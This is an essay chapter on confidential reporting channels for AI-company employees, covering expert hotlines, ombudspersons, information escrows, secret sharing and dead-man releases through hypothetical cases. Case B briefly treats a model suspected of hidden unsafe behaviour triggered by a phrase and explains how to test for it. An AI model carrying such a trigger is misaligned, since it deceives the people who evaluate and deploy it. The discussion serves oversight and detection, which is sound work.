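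### Third Opinion

In September 2024 Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, proposed an AI safety hotline in MIT Technology Review. Workers could discuss a concern with an expert before deciding whether to report it formally. The hotline would serve the caller, unlike the companies' hotlines. Frazier's idea suits people whose main difficulty is doubt, and a few minutes' conversation might settle some of their concerns.

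Three months later, AIWI launched a similar service under its former name, as OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced. The service puts insiders' questions to outside experts in writing. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, it works as follows:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that identifies them or their employer.
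2. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and receive a code for logging back in.
3. AIWI staff refine the question with them, in writing or on an anonymous call with the camera off.
4. AIWI and the insider choose experts, who must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
5. AIWI passes answers and follow-up questions back and forth.
6. The insider decides what to do, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

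AIWI keeps out confidential details mainly by turning a question about one company into a question about standards. It gives the example of Tom, who works at an invented lab that doesn't publish its model evaluations. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. With AIWI's help, he instead asks under what circumstances any lab should publish evaluations and what leading labs have done. The experts' answers let him judge his own lab without naming it. AIWI also asks insiders to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess its source.

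The service collects much less than a lawyer would, and less than Psst, a non-profit that stores what insiders know for possible later use. Anyone who broke into it would find recent questions and few facts about any company. But gathering answers can take weeks, which is too slow if a model is due for release within days. And because AIWI needs only the type of organisation the insider works for, it may not know whether an expert has ties to that company. The insider can reduce this risk by agreeing only to experts whose names they know.

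AIWI describes Third Opinion's process in detail but does not say how many questions it has received or answered. It could keep a count even while deleting conversations, and if it published a yearly total, nervous insiders could see whether others had used the service.

### Judging a concern from a description

The evaluator in Case A could ask Third Opinion when a developer may publish a lower risk score than its test recorded. An expert might answer that this is acceptable if someone found a grading error, regraded the answers by a written method and disclosed the change, but not if a manager simply asked for a lower number. The evaluator can then look for a record of regrading. If there isn't one, the concern is serious enough to report. The expert does not learn any test question, answer or company name from this exchange.

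Case A doesn't pass completely, because a record of regrading may itself be dishonest, and Third Opinion's experts can't see the answers that would show whether it is. But the evaluator now knows enough to decide whether to contact an official, who can see those answers.

The engineer in Case B knows that hidden unsafe behaviour would be alarming but is unsure whether it exists. Suppose the engineer has seen three unsafe answers to 20 prompts with the suspected phrase and none to 20 prompts without it. If the phrase made no difference, all three would fall in the first group about 12% of the time (20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38). An adviser who knew these figures could explain that the evidence was weak and suggest testing 200 prompts of each kind. If 30 answers with the phrase were then unsafe and none without it, the probability of such a split by chance would be less than one in a billion.

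The adviser would have given useful advice on method but could not have confirmed the result without running the model. The phrase might change the meaning of the request, or the engineer might have used an unfinished version. The figures are internal test results, so under Third Opinion's rules the engineer could ask only how to design such a test. In its policy, OpenAI calls evaluating AI safety concerns "high context" and gives this as a reason to raise them through normal work discussions. This reasoning serves OpenAI's interests, but it is correct for Case B.

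Case C is worse, because even a question about such a training method suggests that somebody has one. Third Opinion's experts are not allowed to reveal the question, but AIWI lets them use it to inform their research, and an expert working on similar methods might learn enough from the question alone. In Case D, an adviser could easily explain whether customers normally get safety limits removed. But very few developers sell such models to government agencies, so the question would have to leave out the customer to avoid identifying the developer.

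### An insider's access or an outsider's freedom

An ombudsperson employed by the developer could open the run log in Case A, or ask a colleague to test the model in Case B, without any file leaving the company. But the developer would pay the ombudsperson and could dismiss them. Staff at AI companies also often hold shares in their employer, and an ombudsperson who held shares could lose money by delaying a model. The company can reduce these conflicts of interest by paying a fixed salary without shares and allowing only the board to end the contract.

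An internal ombudsperson also needs to be able to take concerns to someone with authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety rules that 12 companies had published and found independent oversight largely absent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The study scored written commitments, so some companies may have better oversight than they describe. If a company has no independent oversight, its ombudsperson may have to take the concern back to the managers who caused the problem.

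An outside adviser has no company salary to lose but knows only what the employee can describe. An employee could use both roles in sequence, first asking Third Opinion whether a concern was worth pursuing, then telling an ombudsperson where to look. This keeps secrets from the outsider and spares the ombudsperson from investigating every rumour, but the second step still relies on someone the company employs.

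German companies have hired outside lawyers as ombudspersons. The lawyer listens to an employee's concern and passes it to the company without naming the employee. This protects the employee's identity better than an internal office does, but the company pays the lawyer and decides what to investigate. The protection also has limits. In 2016, a court in Bochum let prosecutors seize a whistleblower's papers from one such lawyer.

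METR's team at Anthropic has the opposite strengths, with employee-like access and a separate employer. But its job is to assess risks, not to counsel employees or help resolve their complaints. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers of its risk reports. An employee could suggest a question to one of them, but a reviewer who is there for only one report is harder to approach discreetly than someone with a permanent office.

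A stronger hybrid would combine outside appointment with inside access:

1. A regulator or an independent panel appoints the ombudsperson. The developer may object only by proving a conflict of interest.
2. All frontier developers pay into one fund. If six contribute equally and one withdraws in anger, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas an office paid for by that company alone would close.
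3. The ombudsperson serves a single fixed term, owns no shares in any developer and may not join one for two years afterwards.
4. They work at the developer and can read its evaluation records and messages, but cannot copy them. The appointing body holds the log of what they open, so managers cannot use it to trace a visitor.
5. If the developer does not resolve a concern, they may, with the employee's consent, give an official with inspection powers a description and pointers.

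In Case A, the evaluator would tell the ombudsperson the run number in an informal conversation. The ombudsperson would open that run during a regular check of many runs, find that it doesn't match the published score, and ask an official to inspect the records. In Case B, the ombudsperson would need authority to bring in a tester. Cases C and D raise the same difficulties as a reading room does. The ombudsperson would remember the training method, and the appointing body must be independent of the agency that bought the model.

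The hybrid adds some leak risk, because one more person can see almost everything. A spy would value the post highly, so the appointing body should vet candidates as strictly as the developer vets its own security staff. Developers may also resist giving such access to someone they didn't choose, and they can refuse unless a law requires it.

Even a well-placed ombudsperson could not overturn a dismissal. Ombudspersons customarily keep no records, so one who works at an AI developer should offer each visitor a signed receipt, as a government office would, showing only the date and general subject of the visit. The visitor can refuse it.

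## Escrow and conditional release

A signed receipt shows that an employee visited an ombudsperson, but not what the employee said. Escrow can preserve the whole report while the employee decides whether to go further. In an escrow, a third party holds something, such as a house buyer's deposit, and releases it only when a stated condition is met. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) applies the idea to information that people hesitate to disclose. The depositor says in advance who may receive the information and when, and the holder has little discretion over either.

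An employee of an AI company could put four different things into escrow.

| What the holder keeps | How it helps the reporter | What escapes if the holder leaks |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation | Records what the reporter knew and when, and can go to an official later | The accusation, and any details that suggest who wrote it |
| An identity | Lets the reporter send an unsigned report now and prove later who wrote it | The reporter's name |
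| A pointer and a hash (a fingerprint of the record) | Tells an investigator where the record is, and shows whether anyone has changed it | Names and labels that mean little outside the company |
| The documents themselves | Preserves proof even if the company destroys the originals | Everything in them |

Only the documents put sensitive assets outside the company. Case C is a partial exception, because describing its training method could reveal the method. Escrow is a particularly bad place for a sensitive document because nobody knows how long the holder will have to guard it.

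### Waiting for a second report

A matching escrow keeps an allegation sealed until a second person makes one about the same subject. It is meant for people who would support an accusation but are afraid to start one. Ayres and Unkovic's main example is sexual harassment. The first victim to complain may face retaliation alone, with only her word against the harasser's, and she can't tell whether there are other victims. A second complaint is safer because the first supports it, but if every victim waits to be second, nobody complains.

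A depositor doesn't know whether her allegation is the first or the second, but she knows that nobody will act on hers alone. The secrecy also makes the allegations better evidence. If two people who have never spoken describe the same behaviour, and neither knew the other had come forward, an investigator has less reason to suspect that one copied the other.

But an escrow can reduce the number of complaints that anyone investigates. Some people who would have complained openly will instead make a deposit that may never be matched. Ayres and Unkovic call unmatched deposits orphaned. They simulated a university where some professors harass between one and four students, and assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow. They assumed that if the university offered one, 5% of those people would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have stayed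 silent. Two deposits about the same professor would trigger release.

In Ayres and Unkovic's model, the escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would be investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%, although about 74% of deposits were orphaned, meaning they were never matched. When the escrow required three deposits instead of two, 97.1% were orphaned. For professors with only one victim, the chance of an investigation fell from 10% to 9.5%. The escrow did slight harm overall if 70% of victims would have complained openly. The model's inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the exact results matter less than the pattern. Matching works best where most people would otherwise stay silent and several of them know about the wrongdoing.

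Both conditions may hold at an AI company, but a match may prove less there than in harassment cases. Each harassment victim describes a separate incident, whereas two AI employees may describe the same test, or one may repeat what the other said. Ayres and Unkovic also warn that officials who get used to matched complaints may take single ones less seriously. That would be a serious problem in Case B, where one engineer may be the only person who suspects the hidden behaviour.

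### Callisto's experience with matching

Callisto, an American non-profit, has run a matching escrow for survivors of sexual assault since 2015. Its first website let students write a private, time-stamped record, send it to their college, or have the college see it only if another student named the same person. Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* covers 12 colleges and a theatre, with about 162,000 students. Users entered 30.1% of their completed records into the matching system and sent 13.7% to their college. That year 15% of the records in the matching system had a match, compared with 10% since the launch.

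Most deposits therefore stayed sealed, as in the simulation, though some may have matched later. Callisto also reports that survivors who visited the site were six times more likely to report an assault than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the site caused more reports, because people already thinking of reporting were probably more likely to visit it.

Callisto ended its partnerships with colleges in 2019 and began to serve survivors directly, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. A legal counsellor now checks each match and contacts each survivor separately. Callisto asks only for the state where the incident happened, a way to contact the survivor, and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number. In a two-year pilot of this system, Callisto again found matches for 15% of entries, some of them between people on different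 campuses. An escrow for AI workers could ask for just as little, since the names of the company and the model and the type of concern would be enough to find a match.

The holder may also fail before the condition is met. In September 2024, Callisto (2024) announced that it would probably have to close unless it raised $1 million. It stopped opening new accounts and warned that if it dissolved, it would have to delete everyone's data after giving users time to download their written records. Callisto later restored the full service. A depositor should therefore ask at the start what will happen to the deposit if the holder runs out of money.

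### Psst's digital safe

TIME describes a similar service for people in technology companies and government. Psst, a non-profit founded in September 2024, opened its "Safe" on 20 January 2025. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder, had spent more than a decade representing whistleblowers and similar clients in national security and technology, and thought that people fared better when they came forward as a group than when they did so alone. Psst calls the Safe a form of "information escrow" and mentions AI as one of the concerns it is meant for.

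Psst accepts non-public information that a depositor believes the public has an interest in. This can be a single fragment, or a worry that the depositor isn't sure is justified. Complaints about one bad manager usually fall outside its remit, and it tries to refer those people to someone else. According to Psst, a depositor writes a detailed description and chooses what happens next:

1. The deposit stays sealed until it matches another one, and then a lawyer contacts the depositor.
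2. Psst's lawyers read the deposit now and give advice.
3. Nobody else reads it, and the depositor keeps a dated record for later.

The depositor's browser encrypts the text before sending it, and only Psst's legal team has the key. Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that its lawyers can look for matches by hand. When they find one, they decrypt both deposits to check it and speak to each depositor separately. Neither depositor learns who the other is unless they choose to work together. Even after a match, nothing goes to a regulator or a journalist without the depositor's consent.

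This protects people who change their minds, but they have to trust the lawyers who hold the key. TIME points out that an adversary could sue Psst for the key, and that legal privilege works only against opponents who respect the law. Psst promises to fight any such attempt in court. That promise offers more protection for a description written to get legal advice than for a company document, because American courts generally don't treat an existing document as privileged just because a client gave it to a lawyer.

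Another reason to prefer a lawyer as the holder is that the 2016 trade secret immunity may not cover a deposit with a friend or a technology company, or one that no lawyer will read. Psst's FAQ has no advice about leaving out trade secrets or hazardous test results. Psst could ask AI workers to describe such material and say where it is, which is all its lawyers need to find a match.

ASML, a laboratory at Harvard, has built tools that would reduce the trust depositors must place in Psst's staff. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes ways for people to prove that they work at a company without giving their names, and a prototype that splits each encrypted deposit among several independent servers. The servers release the pieces to the recipient only when enough deposits match in company and type of concern.

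Broad labels make this kind of automatic matching unreliable. One employee might report a false test score and another a badly guarded server room, and both might choose the label "AI safety". Psst's lawyers can now spot the difference, but only after decrypting and reading both deposits. Narrower labels would prevent some false matches but would also miss true ones when two people describe the same problem differently.

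### Splitting a secret among several holders

The prototype is a form of threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of shares recovers the secret and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known version in 1979.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The depositor draws a straight line that starts at the secret and has a randomly chosen slope, here 3:

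f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means the depositor divides each result by 17 and keeps the remainder, so every value lies between 0 and 16. The first holder gets f(1) = 8, the second gets f(2) = 11 and the third gets f(3) = 14. The secret is f(0), the line's starting value, which no holder gets.

Two points determine a line. If the first two holders compare their shares, they see that the line rises by 3, from 8 to 11, so they go back one step from 8 and find 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third holders see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, and get the same answer. The second and third holders go back two steps from 11 and find 11 − 6 = 5.

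The first holder knows only that the line passes through 8. If the secret were 0, a slope of 8 would fit. If it were 12, a slope of 13 would fit, because 12 + 13 = 25, and 25 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the depositor chose the slope at random, so the holder has no reason to prefer one secret over another, however much computing power they have. To require three shares instead of two, the depositor uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

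Real systems use far larger numbers, and the secret is usually the key to an encrypted file. Splitting the key makes both theft and loss less likely. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving up a share under pressure, independently of the others. A single holder with the whole key would expose it 10% of the time. With three holders and a threshold of two, the chance falls to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If each holder also has a 10% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing the key also falls from 10% to 2.8%. These percentages are invented, and three holders in one country are less independent than the calculation assumes, since one court could order all of them to cooperate.

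### Secure allegation escrows

Secret sharing alone doesn't solve the problem of matching, because holders who can't read two allegations can't easily tell whether they concern the same person. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, designed a system in which several independent organisations find matches without reading the allegations. It works as follows:

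1. Registration: users prove who they are and receive a set of single-use digital keys. Each organisation sees only a share of each key.
2. Filing: a user connects anonymously and presents one key. The organisations can check that it belongs to a registered user but can't tell which one. The user sends the encrypted allegation, along with shares of what is needed to decrypt it and to identify its subject.
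3. Matching: the organisations jointly compute a code from the subject of each allegation. Two allegations about the same subject produce the same code, and the code doesn't reveal what the subject is.
4. Release: when enough allegations match, a majority of the organisations combine their shares and send the texts and the users' names to an authority chosen in advance.

Each user sets a threshold, which is the number of matching allegations, including their own, that must be released together. Suppose three people accuse the same person, with thresholds of two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because three allegations are too few for the person who wanted five, and the other two alone are too few for the person who wanted three. If a fourth person then files with a threshold of three, the system releases the allegations with thresholds of two, three and three. The allegation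 with a threshold of five stays sealed.

With this design, users no longer have to trust any single holder to keep a secret. An accused manager who bribes or threatens one or two of the five organisations learns neither the allegation nor the accuser's name, but three organisations together could reveal everything. Arun and colleagues therefore suggest choosing organisations under different governments and with different interests.

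Users still have to trust whoever checks their identities and the authority that receives the released allegations. Arun and colleagues suggest that an employer could check identities, and that a company could ask all staff to register when they join. Universal registration is a good idea because a person who signs up a week after a disputed test would attract attention. But an AI developer shouldn't control the process, because it could delay or refuse to register staff it distrusts. An outside body could register everyone from a staff list.

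In any matching escrow, a suspicious manager may also file a fake allegation to find out whether a real one exists. If a manager made a false deposit with Psst about their own project and a lawyer called to say there was a match, the manager would know that somebody else had reported the project. Proof of employment wouldn't prevent this, because the manager does work there. Arun and colleagues try to deter fake allegations by tying every allegation to a real name, which the authority sees when the group is released. Their system also stops a user from setting an impossibly high threshold to look for matches without risking release. It compares two allegations only if both are waiting for the same number of others, so the fake is as likely to be released as the real one.

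A related proposal, *Cryptography for #MeToo*, also hides the identity of the accused and makes false accusations traceable. According to Arun and colleagues, it uses a single threshold for everyone and slows down as allegations accumulate. Their own system does a fixed amount of work for each new allegation, so an opponent can't easily overwhelm it with junk allegations. They built a prototype and proved the system secure under stated assumptions. But a prototype can't show whether frightened employees would understand the system well enough to trust it.

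### Release as insurance

The escrows described so far hold information until another person comes forward, but others release it when something happens to the depositor. Ayres and Unkovic mention an example from Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Day of the Jackal*, in which a man who has made a gun for an assassin protects himself with a letter that others will open if he doesn't come home.

A whistleblower might use the same idea to support the insurance premise, that having copies makes a reporter harder to punish. On this argument, an opponent silences a reporter to keep information secret. If silencing the reporter would publish the information, the opponent gains nothing by it, and an opponent who knows this will leave the reporter alone.

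In July 2010, WikiLeaks put a large encrypted file named "insurance" online, and many people downloaded it. That December, its founder, Julian Assange, told readers of the Guardian that the key parts of WikiLeaks' material would be released automatically if something happened to the organization. British police arrested him a few days later. He spent almost seven years in Ecuador's London embassy and five in a British prison, and no key to the file is publicly known. He may never have intended an arrest to trigger the release, so the case doesn't show that such insurance fails, but it does show that a government may prosecute someone who claims to have it.

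Edward Snowden's arrangements were less clear from the start. Snowden was a contractor who gave journalists secret National Security Agency documents in 2013. The journalist Glenn Greenwald said Snowden had left encrypted copies with several people, who would get full access if anything happened to him. Later that year, the Washington Post asked Snowden about an automatic release. He replied that it sounded "more like a suicide switch" and would make no sense.

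### Why insurance can backfire

Snowden's objection was that other governments would have liked to read the documents the US government wanted to keep secret. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, wrote in 2013 that in Snowden's place he would worry more about someone killing him to get the documents released than about someone killing him to prevent their release. Similarly, if an AI company employee's insurance file included model weights, a criminal group that wanted the weights would have a reason to trigger their release. The more valuable the file was, the more danger the employee would be in.

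A release can also happen by mistake. Ayres and Unkovic describe a website that assumed its users had died unless they logged in to stop their messages. It would treat a user who was in hospital or had forgotten to log in as dead. Even a small risk adds up over time. If the chance of a false trigger were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Encrypted copies on strangers' computers are especially hard to control. In 2011 a book by two Guardian journalists printed a password that Assange had given the newspaper. The journalists said they had understood the password to be temporary. It opened an encrypted file, separate from the "insurance" file, that was by then circulating online. The file contained about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, including the names of people who had spoken to diplomats in confidence. Nobody could withdraw the file once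 people realized that the published password opened it.

Holders are another weakness. An opponent may threaten them, and a court may order them to hand over what they have or forbid them to publish it. Splitting the key among holders in several countries makes them harder to threaten or compel, but also makes it harder for the reporter to cancel a release that is no longer justified. Like an official at an AI office, a holder may also decide that the public deserves to see the material now.

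Insurance also resembles blackmail. Ayres and Unkovic describe a Denver clinic where patients addicted to cocaine wrote letters confessing their drug use, which the clinic would send if they relapsed, for example to a doctor's licensing board. The economist Thomas Schelling called this self-blackmail. It is relatively harmless because the patients threaten only themselves, whereas a reporter with insurance threatens someone else. A reporter who asks only to be spared unlawful retaliation has a much better moral claim than one who asks for money, but the company could still tell a court that an employee had threatened to publish its secrets. The reporter would then have to defend the threat as well as the original disclosure.

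Even if the threat works, it may leave the public worse off. A threat to publish protects the reporter only while the information is secret, so the reporter has a reason to keep quiet about a danger that other people need to know about. An employee who finds that a model helps people make biological weapons should want an official to know about it even if the company never retaliates.

### Release to a regulator or to the public

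Most of these problems are smaller if the recipient is a regulator and the deposit contains only a description and pointers. A false trigger would then let an official read the report earlier than the reporter intended, which could expose the reporter but wouldn't give anyone a weapon or a model. A thief would have little to gain by forcing the release. The law also protects confidential reports to officials more readily than publication.

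A conditional release to a regulator may deter a company less than one to a newspaper, and the regulator may bury the report. The person reporting the concern can reduce that second risk by naming another recipient in advance, such as a member of Congress, who receives the same description if the regulator does nothing. Public release is easier to justify if officials have failed to act and the material contains no sensitive assets. No conditional release to any recipient should include model weights or instructions for making a weapon, because the harm from one mistake would be permanent.

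Sealing a report has drawbacks, whoever the recipient is. Until an official receives it, the laws that protect reports to officials may not apply, and nobody can ask the company to preserve the evidence. If the company's software deletes messages after 90 days, a report held for four months until there is a match may refer to a thread that no longer exists.

### A thread with four members

That delay is a serious problem for the evaluator in Case A. If the message thread has four members, including the manager, only two other people are likely to know that the manager asked for a lower score. If each of them has a 15% chance of making a deposit, as Ayres and Unkovic assumed for silent victims, the chance of a match is 28% (1 − 0.85²). Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want 50 others to come forward, which would be impossible here.

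A match would not give the evaluator much anonymity in such a small group either. If the manager knew that one of the other three members had reported him, each would have a one in three chance of being that person, rising to two in three if he knew that two had. Matching does give the evaluator support from a colleague, and an official would find two accounts more convincing than one.

The evaluator would do better to send a description and pointers to an official with inspection powers before the model is released. Escrow is more useful as a backup. A lawyer could hold the same text and send it to a second official if the first did not reply by an agreed date. The dated copy would also serve the same purpose as an office's signed receipt if the company later dismissed the evaluator. Neither use requires the run log to leave the company.

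### When the buyer is a government agency

Escrow suits Case D better, because the proof contains no sensitive asset and the first recipient may be under pressure to ignore the report. The employee could report to the agency's inspector general and ask a lawyer to send the same description to members of Congress from both parties if the inspector general did nothing or lost their job. The law that protects contractors' staff would cover both reports.

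Psst gives priority to people in American government bodies as well as technology workers, so a matching deposit could also come from an official on the government side of the contract who saw the safety limits being removed. But the official might name the agency as the organisation concerned while the employee names the developer. A system that requires identical labels would miss the match, so an escrow should let people name every organisation involved.

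The employee in Case D has the strongest reason to want insurance, because the opponent may be a government that can investigate the escrow holder as well as the reporter. Splitting the description among a lawyer and two other holders would make it harder to suppress. But if any of it is classified, giving it to people without clearance could be a crime, even under a private escrow agreement. The employee would then need a lawyer with the right clearance, or have to go straight to the inspector general or the congressional committees that are allowed to receive such material.
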